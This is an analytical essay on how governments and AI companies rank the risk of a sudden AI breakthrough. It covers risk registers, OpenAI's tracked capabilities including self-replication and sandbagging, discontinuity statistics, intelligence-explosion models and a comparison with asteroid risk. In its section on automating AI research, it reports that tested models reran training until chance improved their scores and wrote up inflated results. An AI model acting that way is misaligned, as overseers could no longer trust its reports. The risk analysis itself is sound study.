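A sudden AI breakthrough would obviously have widespread consequences, but its urgency is harder to judge. The World Internet Conference defines urgency by how much harm is already occurring, how fast it can spread and how little time there is to intervene. Such a breakthrough has caused no harm so far, but it would leave almost no time to intervene. The conference sets no numerical thresholds and does not explain how to weigh these factors against each other.

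The publication calls for particular emphasis on safeguards before deployment when progress could lead towards superintelligence, and it says developers should proceed cautiously until they can show that such systems are safe and controllable. That puts such a leap in the top right of the grid. But the most pressing current concerns it lists are misuse and crime, false information, and failures in critical systems, all of which have already caused harm. It says catastrophic risks need forward-looking assessment because people understand too little about what could trigger them.

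The two orderings need not conflict, because one is based on where harm is greatest now and the other on what kind of response a situation needs. Safeguards before deployment help only if the developers know they have something dangerous, and the imagined laboratory might not realise this until its system was already far beyond human ability.

### Acute and chronic risks in the UK

The UK government keeps separate lists of acute and chronic risks. Acute risks are distinct events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire, a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are long-term problems that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

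UK officials place each acute risk on a grid with five levels of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic. They do not score chronic risks this way, because they consider the usual probability-based methods less effective for systemic, enduring problems. For the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, they used scenarios and workshops about the future instead. Its entry on AI names two longer-term uncertainties: how many jobs AI will displace or create, and whether an arms race will make international agreement harder. The entry does not mention a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

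The imagined leap would be an acute event, but officials list its subject as a chronic risk. If they scored the leap as an acute risk, a 0.4% chance would put it in the second-lowest likelihood band (0.2% to 1%), and its impact would fall in the highest impact band. Davis's estimate for autonomous AI comes to less than 0.025% over five years, which would put the leap in the lowest likelihood band.

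Officials who compile the government's risk register might well decline to score a sudden AI breakthrough. The register uses what the government calls reasonable worst-case scenarios, meaning the worst plausible version of each risk after leaving out "highly unlikely extremes". This works well for floods, because officials can leave out the most extreme flood imaginable and still have a serious one to plan for. If they leave out the extreme version of a sudden breakthrough, they may have no scenario left to score.

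However, officials can score an event without knowing its details. The register includes "disease X", a future pandemic from a germ that nobody has identified yet. Officials give it a 5% to 25% chance over five years and rate its impact as catastrophic. They can do this because pandemics are a known type of event.

The government still monitors the danger, even though it is on the chronic list. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied to a question about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In his written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he did not say whether it would, but he said that the science department has a separate AI risk register that includes such scenarios. The following week Kanishka Narayan, a minister in that department, wrote in another answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*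 (2026), that the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, "including the possibility of very rapid progress".

The division may matter more outside government. Hospitals, councils and businesses use the public register to plan. They are likely to find AI described there as something that makes other emergencies, such as cyberattacks, worse, and not as a possible emergency in itself.

### OpenAI's five criteria

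OpenAI tracks a capability of its models only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. "Net new" means roughly that the risk did not exist before AI created it. OpenAI has established tests and safeguards for the capabilities it tracks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists these as biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

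OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has "research categories" for capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. Examples include a model copying itself without human help and "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The company invests in better ways to describe and measure the danger from these capabilities.

The imagined leap meets most of the criteria. It would be severe and new, and its effects could be both instantaneous and irremediable. People disagree about whether it is plausible. It cannot be measured, because nobody can test a model that does not exist, so at best it would belong in a research category. The exception would be a leap that came from one of OpenAI's models improving itself, because the company already tracks self-improvement. A leap at another laboratory would be outside the framework.

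Two of the company's rules, however, favour sudden events over gradual ones. It tracks a risk only if it is instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, counts harm as severe if a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Barak's hot mess could cause far more damage than that in total without any one incident reaching the threshold.

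### The faults of likelihood-by-impact grids

Grids like the UK government's are common but often criticized. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the main problems in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Very different risks can end up in the same cell, and a small risk can get a higher rating than a large one. The errors are worst when severe events tend to be rare and frequent ones mild, as in a comparison between sudden breakthroughs and everyday cybercrime. In such cases, a grid can do worse than ranking at random.

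Suppose an analyst uses the UK likelihood bands with a top severity level that starts at a million deaths, as in the Delphi study. One risk has a 4% chance of killing two million people, so its expected loss is 80,000 lives. The imagined leap has a 0.4% chance and would kill all eight billion people, so its expected loss is 32 million lives, or 400 times as many. Both risks get the top severity score, but the leap gets the lower rating because the first risk is in the 1% to 5% likelihood band and the leap is in the band below.

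This happens because the severity scale stops at a million deaths. Killing everyone gets the same severity rating as killing one person in 8,000, but being ten times less likely still moves the sudden breakthrough down a likelihood band. The likelihood scale has a similar problem at its lower end. Multiplying Davis's estimate by seven would leave the risk in the same cell, even though it would be a very different claim about the future.

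The length of the assessment period can also affect a risk's likelihood rating. UK officials assess accidents and natural hazards over the next five years but malicious acts over only two, because malicious threats change faster. If criminals produced the imagined leap on purpose, the same yearly chance would come to about 0.16% over two years, and the leap would drop into the lowest likelihood band.

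Analysts can also lower a risk's ranking by splitting it into several entries. Suppose there is a 6% chance that AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. As a single entry, this risk is in the 5% to 25% band. If an analyst instead lists three separate, equally likely ways it could happen, each has a 2% chance and is in the band below, though the total danger is the same.

A grid is still useful for some purposes despite these faults. The UK government prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as disruption to essential services, and keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams that it can use whatever the cause. Officials doing this work rarely need to know which of two unlikely disasters has the greater expected loss. But a funder choosing between a project on cyberattacks and one on sudden breakthroughs has to make that comparison, and a grid could easily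 give the wrong answer.

### Risks that drop out before anyone estimates them

Some ranking rules put a sudden breakthrough lower on the list before anyone judges how likely it is. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is measurable, and Barak wants restrictions to address measurable risks. The World Internet Conference counts present harm towards urgency. Even if the chance of the imagined breakthrough rose from 0.4% to 10%, OpenAI would still have no model to test, and there would still be no present harm to count.

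There are good reasons for such rules. Without measurements, a company cannot say when a capability has become too dangerous, and it is hard to know whether a safeguard works. Evidence of present harm also helps limit speculation. It is easy to describe new ways the world could end, and an organisation that set up a programme for each would have few resources left for current problems.

However, these rules select risks that an organisation can manage with its existing tools, which may leave out some of the largest risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk that seems catastrophic and impossible to mitigate might call for a different approach, such as restricting deployment, pausing development or helping society adapt. Someone who drops the risk because nobody can measure it never considers these options.

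Analysts could follow the rules and still account for wildcards by treating them as health officials treat Disease X, the placeholder name for an unknown germ that could cause a future pandemic. Officials estimate the chance of any such pandemic and describe its consequences in general terms, without guessing which germ will cause it. An organisation could likewise estimate the chance of any large, sudden jump in AI over the next five years without guessing what the new method would be. It would have less evidence to use, because there have been many pandemics but no sudden leap to superintelligence. The closest substitute is the record of past jumps in AI and other technologies.

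## How likely a sudden breakthrough is

The argument for a low ranking starts from the premise that a sudden breakthrough in AI is improbable. People who accept this premise usually argue that most technologies have improved a little at a time, so AI probably will too. The historical record supports a low probability but leaves a lot of room for disagreement about how low.

### Jumps in other technologies

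The most detailed evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). Its researchers looked for inventions that seemed to have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin and penicillin, and collected data on 38 trends from 21 case studies. They found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to a century or more. Most were not robust, and only ten events clearly put a technology at least a century ahead of its earlier trend.

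Katja Grace (2020) describes all ten in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power, some 7,000 years ahead of the trend. In 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time to send a short message from more than a week to hours. The list also includes the Pyramid of Djoser, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor from 1987 that worked at a much higher temperature than any before it.

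A technology can jump far ahead of its past trend and still matter very little. The SS Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The size of the jump also depends on the curve used to describe earlier growth in ship size. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential curve, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accounts for how quickly growth was speeding up.

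Such jumps are probably more common in the study's sample than in technology as a whole, because the researchers chose cases where they suspected a jump. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how often they happen.

The estimate also depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. On average, each trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps per year, which implies a 0.5% chance of one over five years. But 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps, so if AI sets a new record every three months, the chance of at least one jump in five years (20 data points) is about 25%. Neither figure suits AI very well. The yearly rate includes millennia when hardly anyone was working on the problem. The rate per data point comes partly from trends with decades between records, which left more time for a large advance than three months of AI research would.

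A century of progress at once is also a very demanding threshold for AI. In 2016 no program could write a coherent essay on a topic of the user's choice, and ten years later AI is refuting conjectures in geometry. Another ten years of progress arriving at once could easily count as a sudden breakthrough. Fifteen events in Grace's list clearly passed the ten-year threshold.

AI has had fewer sudden jumps than its reputation suggests. AlexNet, the program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to adopt neural networks, was less than ten years ahead of trend, though that trend is uncertain because the contest had only two earlier years of results. AI Impacts also found no jump of ten years or more ahead of trend in computer chess between 1984 and 2018.

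Image recognition and chess are narrow tasks, and a sudden breakthrough has to be general. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests into one score. Among models that do not reason step by step before answering, the best score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus almost a year later. It then reached 132.7 with Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024. That second rise would have taken nearly 19 years at the earlier pace, but the earlier pace is too uncertain to establish a clear jump, because GPT-4's score has an uncertainty range of 120.8 to 130.1.

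### DeepMind's case for smooth progress

Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that progress is smooth relative to inputs and gives four reasons. Jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying to improve. Thousands of researchers split a large problem into smaller ones. If the system needs every part to work, the unsolved parts still limit the system after one is solved. If one part can make up for another, many separate advances average out. Researchers also tend to find the easiest improvements first, so a single idea that produces a large jump becomes harder to find.

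This reassurance depends on how broadly the field is defined. Many people work on AI, but very few may be working on the method that Steven Byrnes expects someone to discover. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual progress, addressed this sort of worry in a 2021 online discussion. He argued that new technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace, and that when the potential reward is large, other people notice and invest well before the new technology takes the lead. Byrnes's scenario avoids this objection only if the new method goes from unimpressive to dominant too quickly for anyone to react.

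DeepMind's second claim is that broad tests have shown no large, sudden jumps as models grew. Owen (2024) found that combined test scores were predictable to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times the computation. That leaves plenty of room for surprise, since a model expected to score 50% could score 30% or 70%. Gadre and colleagues (2024) made more accurate predictions, estimating the average error rate across 17 tasks to within one percentage point with a twentieth of the final model's computation.

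Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. Models sometimes stay at the level of guessing as they grow and then improve abruptly, which researchers call emergence. DeepMind's third claim is that dramatic cases are rare. Its researchers found only a few in which a model went from chance to more than 90% in one step, and their two examples involved roughly ten times as much training computation or more. Other cases may be artefacts of scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found that most apparent jumps in one large collection of tasks came from tests that gave no credit for nearly correct answers. The improvement looked smoother when tests gave partial credit.

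However, people often care about whether an AI succeeds outright. A program that almost works may be useless, and an attack may do no harm if it falls just short. DeepMind acknowledges this, and adds that researchers may not find a measure that shows smooth progress until after a jump has surprised them. The Zero Energy result is exactly the kind of result that DeepMind calls very rare in its third claim. Even if the models had improved gradually, a defender would have had no reason to find that result less alarming.

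Finally, DeepMind claims that specific stories about how a jump could happen seem unlikely, and it concludes that the evidence for continuity is "relatively robust". But the evidence from existing models comes from making similar systems larger, so it gives little information about a new kind of system. DeepMind concedes that a large enough change of paradigm could create new problems and a very different rate of progress, in which case it would have to rethink its whole approach.

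DeepMind expects the current paradigm to last because companies have already bought the chips and trained the workforce for it, and because no rival looks nearly as promising. These are good reasons to expect most investment to stay with it, but they are weaker evidence against a breakthrough that needs little money. DeepMind also notes that the rising cost of today's AI could make cheaper alternatives more attractive.

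DeepMind gives no probability for a change of paradigm, so readers have to estimate it themselves. As an illustration, a 20% chance of a new paradigm in the next ten years, combined with a 25% chance that it would bring a large jump, gives a 5% risk from this source alone. Smooth results from current models are almost no help in estimating either probability.

### Arguments for expecting a jump

One argument for a sudden breakthrough is that intelligence may be simple and researchers are missing one important idea. If that idea accounts for most of the difference between today's programs and a general intelligence, whoever finds it could make a huge advance at once. AI Impacts, in its page on the likelihood of a jump near AGI, says one reason to suspect intelligence is simple is that evolution found human intelligence relatively quickly. But it replies that people have invented many simple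 things, and very few of them caused a jump. It would change its mind if there were strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple among inventions and if very simple inventions often caused jumps.

Researchers may already have the simple method. If it is deep learning, and it only needs more hardware, progress should probably be gradual, because companies add hardware a bit at a time.

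The superconductor on Grace's list shows how a surprising idea can develop. Physicists believed their theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found one in an unexpected ceramic material, at about 30 kelvin. This shocked theorists, but the temperature was not far above the existing trend. The big jump, to over 90 kelvin, came from a related material the following year. Anyone who understood the first discovery had about a year of warning, which is a long time by the standards of Byrnes's scenario.

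Progress can also jump when a technology crosses a threshold. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners, but they could fly only a short distance, so their speed improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. When their range became long enough in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled. AI might similarly improve at reasoning for years before it can keep a long project on track, and then become able to do many new jobs at about the same time.

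DeepMind finds this the most persuasive argument for a jump, but replies that thresholds are common in technology and jumps are still rare. That is a fair point about frequency, but thresholds seem to account for at least three of the ten events on Grace's list: the flight, the missile and nuclear weapons, which need a critical mass of material. Some of these jumps were foreseeable, though, so they were not sudden breakthroughs. Grace points out that anyone comparing the speeds of rockets and planes could have predicted that weapons would suddenly cross the Atlantic much faster once rockets had the range.

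Human evolution provides another argument for a sudden breakthrough. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but only humans build cities and spacecraft. If a fairly small change in the brain made that much difference, a small change to an AI system might also have a large effect. AI Impacts objects that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, and it is far from clear that early humans were dramatically better at those than other apes. A designer who wanted scientists might have produced mediocre ones much earlier, with chimp-sized brains. AI companies aim directly at the abilities people want, so they are likely to find intermediate versions of those abilities. Much of human success may also come from language and shared knowledge rather than from cleverer individuals.

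This reply only weakens the argument, because companies can aim only at abilities they know how to measure and train. If nobody knows how to train some important general skill, developers are in much the same position as evolution for that skill. Grace introduced these arguments in a short post, *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace 2018), and found none of them that compelling. She added that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the subject gave a local takeoff a substantial probability.

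### When AI does the research

AI that improves AI could produce rapid progress without any single large discovery. DeepMind analyses this with a growth model that economists use for research:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{-\beta}I^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software and $I$ is the amount of research going into it. The left side is the rate at which efficiency improves, as a proportion of its current level. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much additional research speeds up improvement, allowing for duplicated work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder each improvement becomes as the easy ones run out, and $\theta$ is a constant.

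Now suppose AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of computer chips, $c$. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so $I=cA$. Putting this into the equation gives:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, better software raises the growth rate, and progress keeps accelerating. If $\lambda$ is smaller, ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and growth slows. Researchers usually express the condition as a ratio, $r=\lambda/\beta$, and ask whether it is above 1.

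The value of $r$ determines the long-run result, but progress could be very fast whether $r$ is above or below 1. The table assumes that $\beta$ is 0.5 and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months.

| $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time to become 32 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 6% longer | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 13 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 8 months |

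With $r$ at 0.83, growth eventually fades, but only after a period that would feel like an explosion to most people. The time to the first doubling may matter more to a government than whether $r$ is slightly above or below 1.

The 0.83 is an estimate by Erdil and colleagues (2024) for computer chess, where the data are best. Its standard error is 0.15, so the true value could well be above 1. Their median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. DeepMind concluded that accelerating growth was plausible and that it should prepare for that possibility.

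Later work has made the estimates look less certain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) points out that the estimates come from years in which companies were also using far more computation. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high levels of computation but fairly small ones at low levels. If the stock of chips stopped growing, $r$ might be lower than past data suggest. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers train models, and nobody knows whether research brings similar returns for running them.

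Chips could also be a limit because researchers need them to run experiments. A million AI systems doing research may get little done if they have to share the computers that a thousand people used before. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far additional thinking can replace additional computation. The estimate depends heavily on the model used for the analysis. When the analysis accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, thinking can replace almost none of the computation, and better software alone may not be enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

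*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), published in October, adds a further requirement. The research must accelerate on two measures:

$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}>1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}>1$$

The first condition, on efficiency, is DeepMind's condition with an added term, $\eta$, for how quickly effective computation grows as the technology improves. The second, on capability, focuses on the tasks that only people can do. The term $\mu$ measures how quickly that set of tasks shrinks as AI improves, and $\sigma$ measures how easily other work can replace those tasks.

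If people must still do a tenth of the research work and nothing can replace it, research could go only ten times as fast as before, even if AI did the rest instantly. For research to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over the remaining human tasks, so AI that gets cheaper but never learns to do them would not cause an explosion.

Inventing new methods seems to be one task that still needs people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a technique for improving language models after their initial training. Epoch compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on a specialised processor and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable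 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

Newer models that seemed to have memorised the paper still did not fully match it, so carrying out the idea was difficult as well as finding it. This was a test of a single technique, and other techniques may be easier to rediscover. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar failure on two other projects. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of resources to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then rejected the agents' work. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of one budget unspent. (The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them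 harsher.)

AI is improving quickly at the better-defined parts of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

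Infobae also reports that OpenAI's researchers on the first stage of training credited people with all the central ideas they identified for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they had developed some of the central ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for much longer. This is only a few people's account of their own work, but this sort of change would matter for the capability condition.

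### Probabilities people have given

Few people have estimated the probability of a sudden breakthrough itself, and most published figures are for related events. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano gave about a 30% chance that the world economy would double within one year without first having doubled over four years. He gave perhaps 10% to 20% to the stranger sort of world that Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines, which is closer to a sudden breakthrough. Although Christiano was arguing for gradual progress, his second estimate is still far above Ernest Davis's figure of less than 1%.

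In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that DeepMind cites, the median respondent put a 20% chance on explosive technological growth within two years of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) put a more than 50% chance on AI leading to at least a century of technological progress in a decade. Both estimates concern speed in calendar time, and either outcome could happen through the feedback process without a jump relative to inputs.

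Christiano gave no deadline, which makes his figure hard to use in a ranking. If the middle of his range, 15%, covers the next thirty years and the risk is the same every year, the risk over five years is about 2.5%. That is around six times the 0.4% in the example of the small laboratory. The five-year figure would be lower if the 15% covered a longer period, and considerably higher if most of the risk falls in the next decade.

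It is therefore reasonable to call a jump relative to inputs "improbable", but the word covers a range of estimates, from Davis's to Christiano's. The evidence does not support calling very fast progress in calendar time improbable.

### How low forecasts have fared

One way to judge such estimates is to check how earlier AI forecasts turned out. A 2022 forecasting tournament had 169 participants, some of them experts on global threats and others "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more severely.

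| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Result on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

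If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended on the rapid improvement of language models, so it is fairer to treat the forecasts as one large mistake about AI than as four separate ones. The forecasters overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

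A mistake of this kind shows that progress was faster than forecasters expected, but a sudden breakthrough would also have to depart from the trend. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The median forecast was much better than most individuals' forecasts, but even it did not clearly beat the rule. This may be partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Still, the result suggests that forecasters could have done better on AI by trusting the trend more, and it gives little reason to think they missed a jump.

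The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to classify. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189* reports that in October OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computation per problem. Fifteen months earlier, AI's best-known achievement in mathematics was a gold-medal performance in a contest for secondary-school students. Someone who looked only at those two dates would probably call the change a jump.

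Intermediate steps included the refutation of the unit-distance conjecture. OpenAI also published the solutions together, so they appeared on one day partly because of when the company chose to announce them. As on Zero Energy, an all-or-nothing score doesn't show how close earlier models came. The most useful check would be to give several older models the same 500 problems and the same amount of computation, and see whether the number of solutions rose steadily.

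For now, an underrated trend seems the better explanation, though not by a wide margin. Progress in mathematics was already fast and included several intermediate results. The gain was also uneven across fields. A breakthrough in general ability should show up in both mathematics and AI research, but in the same month Epoch AI reported that leading models could not reinvent one training technique. However, OpenAI's mathematical results may have come from a stronger model than the ones Epoch AI tested.

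The tournament gives no easy way to decide whose long-term estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. So neither the superforecasters' mistake about the olympiad nor their good record on other subjects is much evidence of whether their estimates of catastrophe are right.

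### Errors in the analysis itself

A very small estimate has a further weakness. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that when an argument gives a tiny probability for a disaster, the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger than the probability it gives. They discussed physicists' assurances that a new particle accelerator could not destroy the Earth, but the point is general. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then:

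$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Davis's estimate is at most 1 in 20,000 per year. Suppose the reasoning behind it has a 90% chance of being sound, and that the true risk is 1 in 200 per year if it is unsound. The sound case then contributes 0.0045 percentage points and the unsound case 0.05, for a total of about 1 in 1,800 per year. That is roughly eleven times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the reasoning is unsound.

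A 10% chance that Davis's argument is mistaken is not especially harsh, because it rests on disputed claims about what intelligence can achieve, and he has already been wrong about how soon programs would understand simple stories. The 1 in 200 is much harder to justify. If the argument fails, another estimate has to replace it, and a critic who chooses a large one will get a large result. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula shows that a tiny estimate needs an extremely reliable argument, but it does not supply a better estimate.

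The correction also has less effect on larger estimates. Someone who starts at 10% and allows a 10% chance that this estimate is mistaken ends up between 9% and 19%, whatever the correct probability would be in that case.

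## How far a breakthrough resembles an asteroid strike

Ernest Davis's estimate for autonomous AI comes to less than 1 in 20,000 per year. Estimates published since 2021 of the chance that an asteroid more than 140 metres across will hit the Earth range from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 11,000 per year, which includes Davis's upper limit. But similar odds are not enough to support the second premise of the argument for a low ranking, which is that a breakthrough, like a random catastrophe, would come without usable warning and regardless of what anyone did.

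### A constant chance per year

Scientists usually model a random catastrophe with a constant hazard rate, λ, which is the chance per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. The probability that it happens within $T$ years is:

$$P=1-e^{-\lambda T}$$

The term $e^{-\lambda T}$ is the chance that no event occurs in $T$ years. When $\lambda T$ is small, $P$ is approximately $\lambda T$, so a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a probability of about 1 in 2,000 over five years. The average interval between events is $1/\lambda$ years.

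Under this model, an impact is no more likely after a thousand years without one. Bruce Betts, chief scientist of the Planetary Society, says in ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026) that a dangerous asteroid will certainly hit eventually if nobody acts, but "it may be tomorrow and it may be 100 years from now".

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) estimated the rate in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* by simulating five million asteroids on realistic orbits for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, a rate of four per billion asteroids per year. Multiplying by the estimated 22,800 real asteroids of this size gives about 1 in 11,000 per year. Three hits is a very small sample, and one more would have changed the result to about 1 in 8,000, or one fewer to about 1 in 17,000. Even so, the result is only about twice an estimate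 from 1958.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects estimates for rarer disasters. The table combines them with the figure from Nugent and colleagues. A supereruption here is an eruption that ejects at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material.

| Event | Average interval | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 140 m | 11,000 years | 0.05% |
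| Asteroid over 1 km | 500,000 years | 0.001% |
| Asteroid over 5 km | 6 million years | 0.00008% |
| Supereruption, 2018 estimate | 17,000 years | 0.03% |
| Supereruption, 2004 estimate | 1.1 million years | 0.0005% |

A constant rate makes the arithmetic easy, but the rate itself may still be very uncertain. The two figures for supereruptions, for example, differ by a factor of about 65.

### What human survival rules out

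Adding up known dangers leaves out any that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall avoid this problem by estimating the risk of extinction from how long humanity has survived. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. It is probably below 1 in 87,000, because at that rate the chance of surviving so long would be only 10%. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers this limit to 1 in 870,000.

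One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, so they will find a long record of survival however dangerous the past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction were frequent, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, and would look back on a short history. When they modelled the development of science as a single chance event, correcting for this bias raised their limits by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if science almost never develops early, which they consider implausible.

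However, their limit covers only dangers that our ancestors faced and that have not grown since. Nobody was building AI 100,000 years ago, so our ancestors' survival is no evidence that AI is safe. They illustrate the difference with nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If just 0.1% of nuclear wars caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes.

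### Comparing the two events

| | Large asteroid impact | Sudden AI breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Existing rocks moving under gravity | Research by people, perhaps with help from AI |
| **Past cases** | Many impacts, and tens of thousands of tracked objects | No clear case in general AI ability, but some jumps in other technologies |
| **Warning** | Years or decades if astronomers find the object in time, otherwise little or none | Disputed, from years to almost none |
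| **Human choice** | People do not send the asteroid, but may be able to deflect it | People choose what to research, build and run |
| **Rate** | Almost constant over centuries | Could rise or fall within a few years |
| **Who gains** | Nobody | Whoever makes the breakthrough, possibly enormously |

The biggest difference is that an AI breakthrough depends on people choosing to do the research, while an asteroid would be on its way without any human action.

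A defender of the asteroid comparison could reply that no single person or organisation has that much control. This supports the claim that one group can do little to prevent a breakthrough, but not the much stronger claim that it would come whatever anyone did. Suppose fifty equally capable groups are searching for a new method, and together they have a 1% chance per year of finding it. If one group stops, the chance falls only to 0.98%, so that group has almost as little control over the breakthrough as over an asteroid. But if all fifty accept a rule that halves each group's chance, the total falls to 0.5%.

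Commercial incentives make such a rule harder to agree on. A company that found a cheap route to superintelligence could become extremely rich, and its rivals know this, whereas no company makes money by bringing an asteroid closer. The prospect of profit also attracts more researchers, which is one reason not to assume that the hazard rate for AI stays constant.

### When the rate changes

The formula for a constant rate is a special case of a more general one:

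$$P=1-\exp\left(-\int_0^T\lambda(t)\,dt\right)$$

This means adding up the yearly rates before working out the probability. In an invented example, a rate of 1% every year gives a five-year total of 0.05 and a probability of about 5%. If the rate instead starts at 1% and doubles yearly, the five rates (1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%) add up to 0.31, and the probability is about 27%.

The two cases are identical in the first year, so an analyst could estimate the current risk correctly and still be wrong by a factor of more than five by treating it as constant. Waiting would not quickly reveal the mistake. The chance of five years without a breakthrough is 95% under the steady rate and 73% under the doubling one, so a quiet period is only weak evidence for the steady rate.

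The timing differs too, because under the doubling rate the fifth year accounts for just over half of the total risk (16 of the 31 percentage points). A safety project that took four years would still be ready for the most dangerous year.

No one has shown that the hazard rate for an AI breakthrough doubles every year. It might fall if researchers run out of easy ideas or if governments restrict the work. If the rate starts at 1% and halves every year, the probability of a breakthrough within five years is only about 2%. Anyone who uses the asteroid model for AI has to defend the assumption of a constant rate, even if they have good evidence about today's rate.

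### How people defend the Earth against asteroids

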